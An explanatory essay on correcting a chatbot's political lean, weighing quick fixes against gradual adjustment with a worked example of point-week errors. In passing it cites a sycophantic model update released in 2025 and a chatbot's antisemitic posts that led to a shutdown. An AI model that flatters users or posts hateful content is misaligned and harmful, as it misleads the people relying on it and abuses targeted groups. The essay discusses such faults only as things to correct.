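A rule based only on numbers could miss faults that nobody thought to measure. After releasing a sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release. Such volunteers could help find faults in a model's political lean, but their feedback, like complaints, shouldn't decide the size of a correction.

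### The harm done while waiting

Slow correction leaves people with a biased chatbot for longer. In the worked run, users get answers four points too far left for seven weeks after the developer confirms the fault. If a city held a referendum on rent control during those weeks, the delay could matter a good deal.

Developers should fix some faults immediately. A false statistic, abuse of a religious group or a refusal to help one party's supporters is wrong whatever the model's average lean, and the developer can correct it or restore an earlier version the same day. The slower procedure is for deciding how far to move the average lean. Grok's antisemitic posts needed an immediate shutdown, but they were little help in deciding how far left or right its answers on tax should be.

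The gain can also be larger when the evidence is good. A gain of 0.2 makes sense for noisy readings, but it would be much too small for an error of eight points measured to within about two. Tests before release help even more, because staff can try several candidates in a week and any overshoot stays inside the company. If previous surveys had shown that the automated test tracked public judgments well, the developer in the example could have kept adjusting the model until a candidate scored near 0, and released that one first.

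The patient developer does only modestly better in the example. Over the 30 weeks after the first release, leaving out the faulty update, its errors add up to 74 point-weeks, compared with 94 for the hasty developer, which corrects every six weeks. Most of the patient developer's total comes from the two-point error it decided to tolerate, so a more precise test and a narrower band would help its users more than quicker corrections would.

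A large first correction is most justified just before an election, when a gradual one would finish too late to help. But the developer would also have no time to repair an overshoot, so it would need to be particularly sure of its test.
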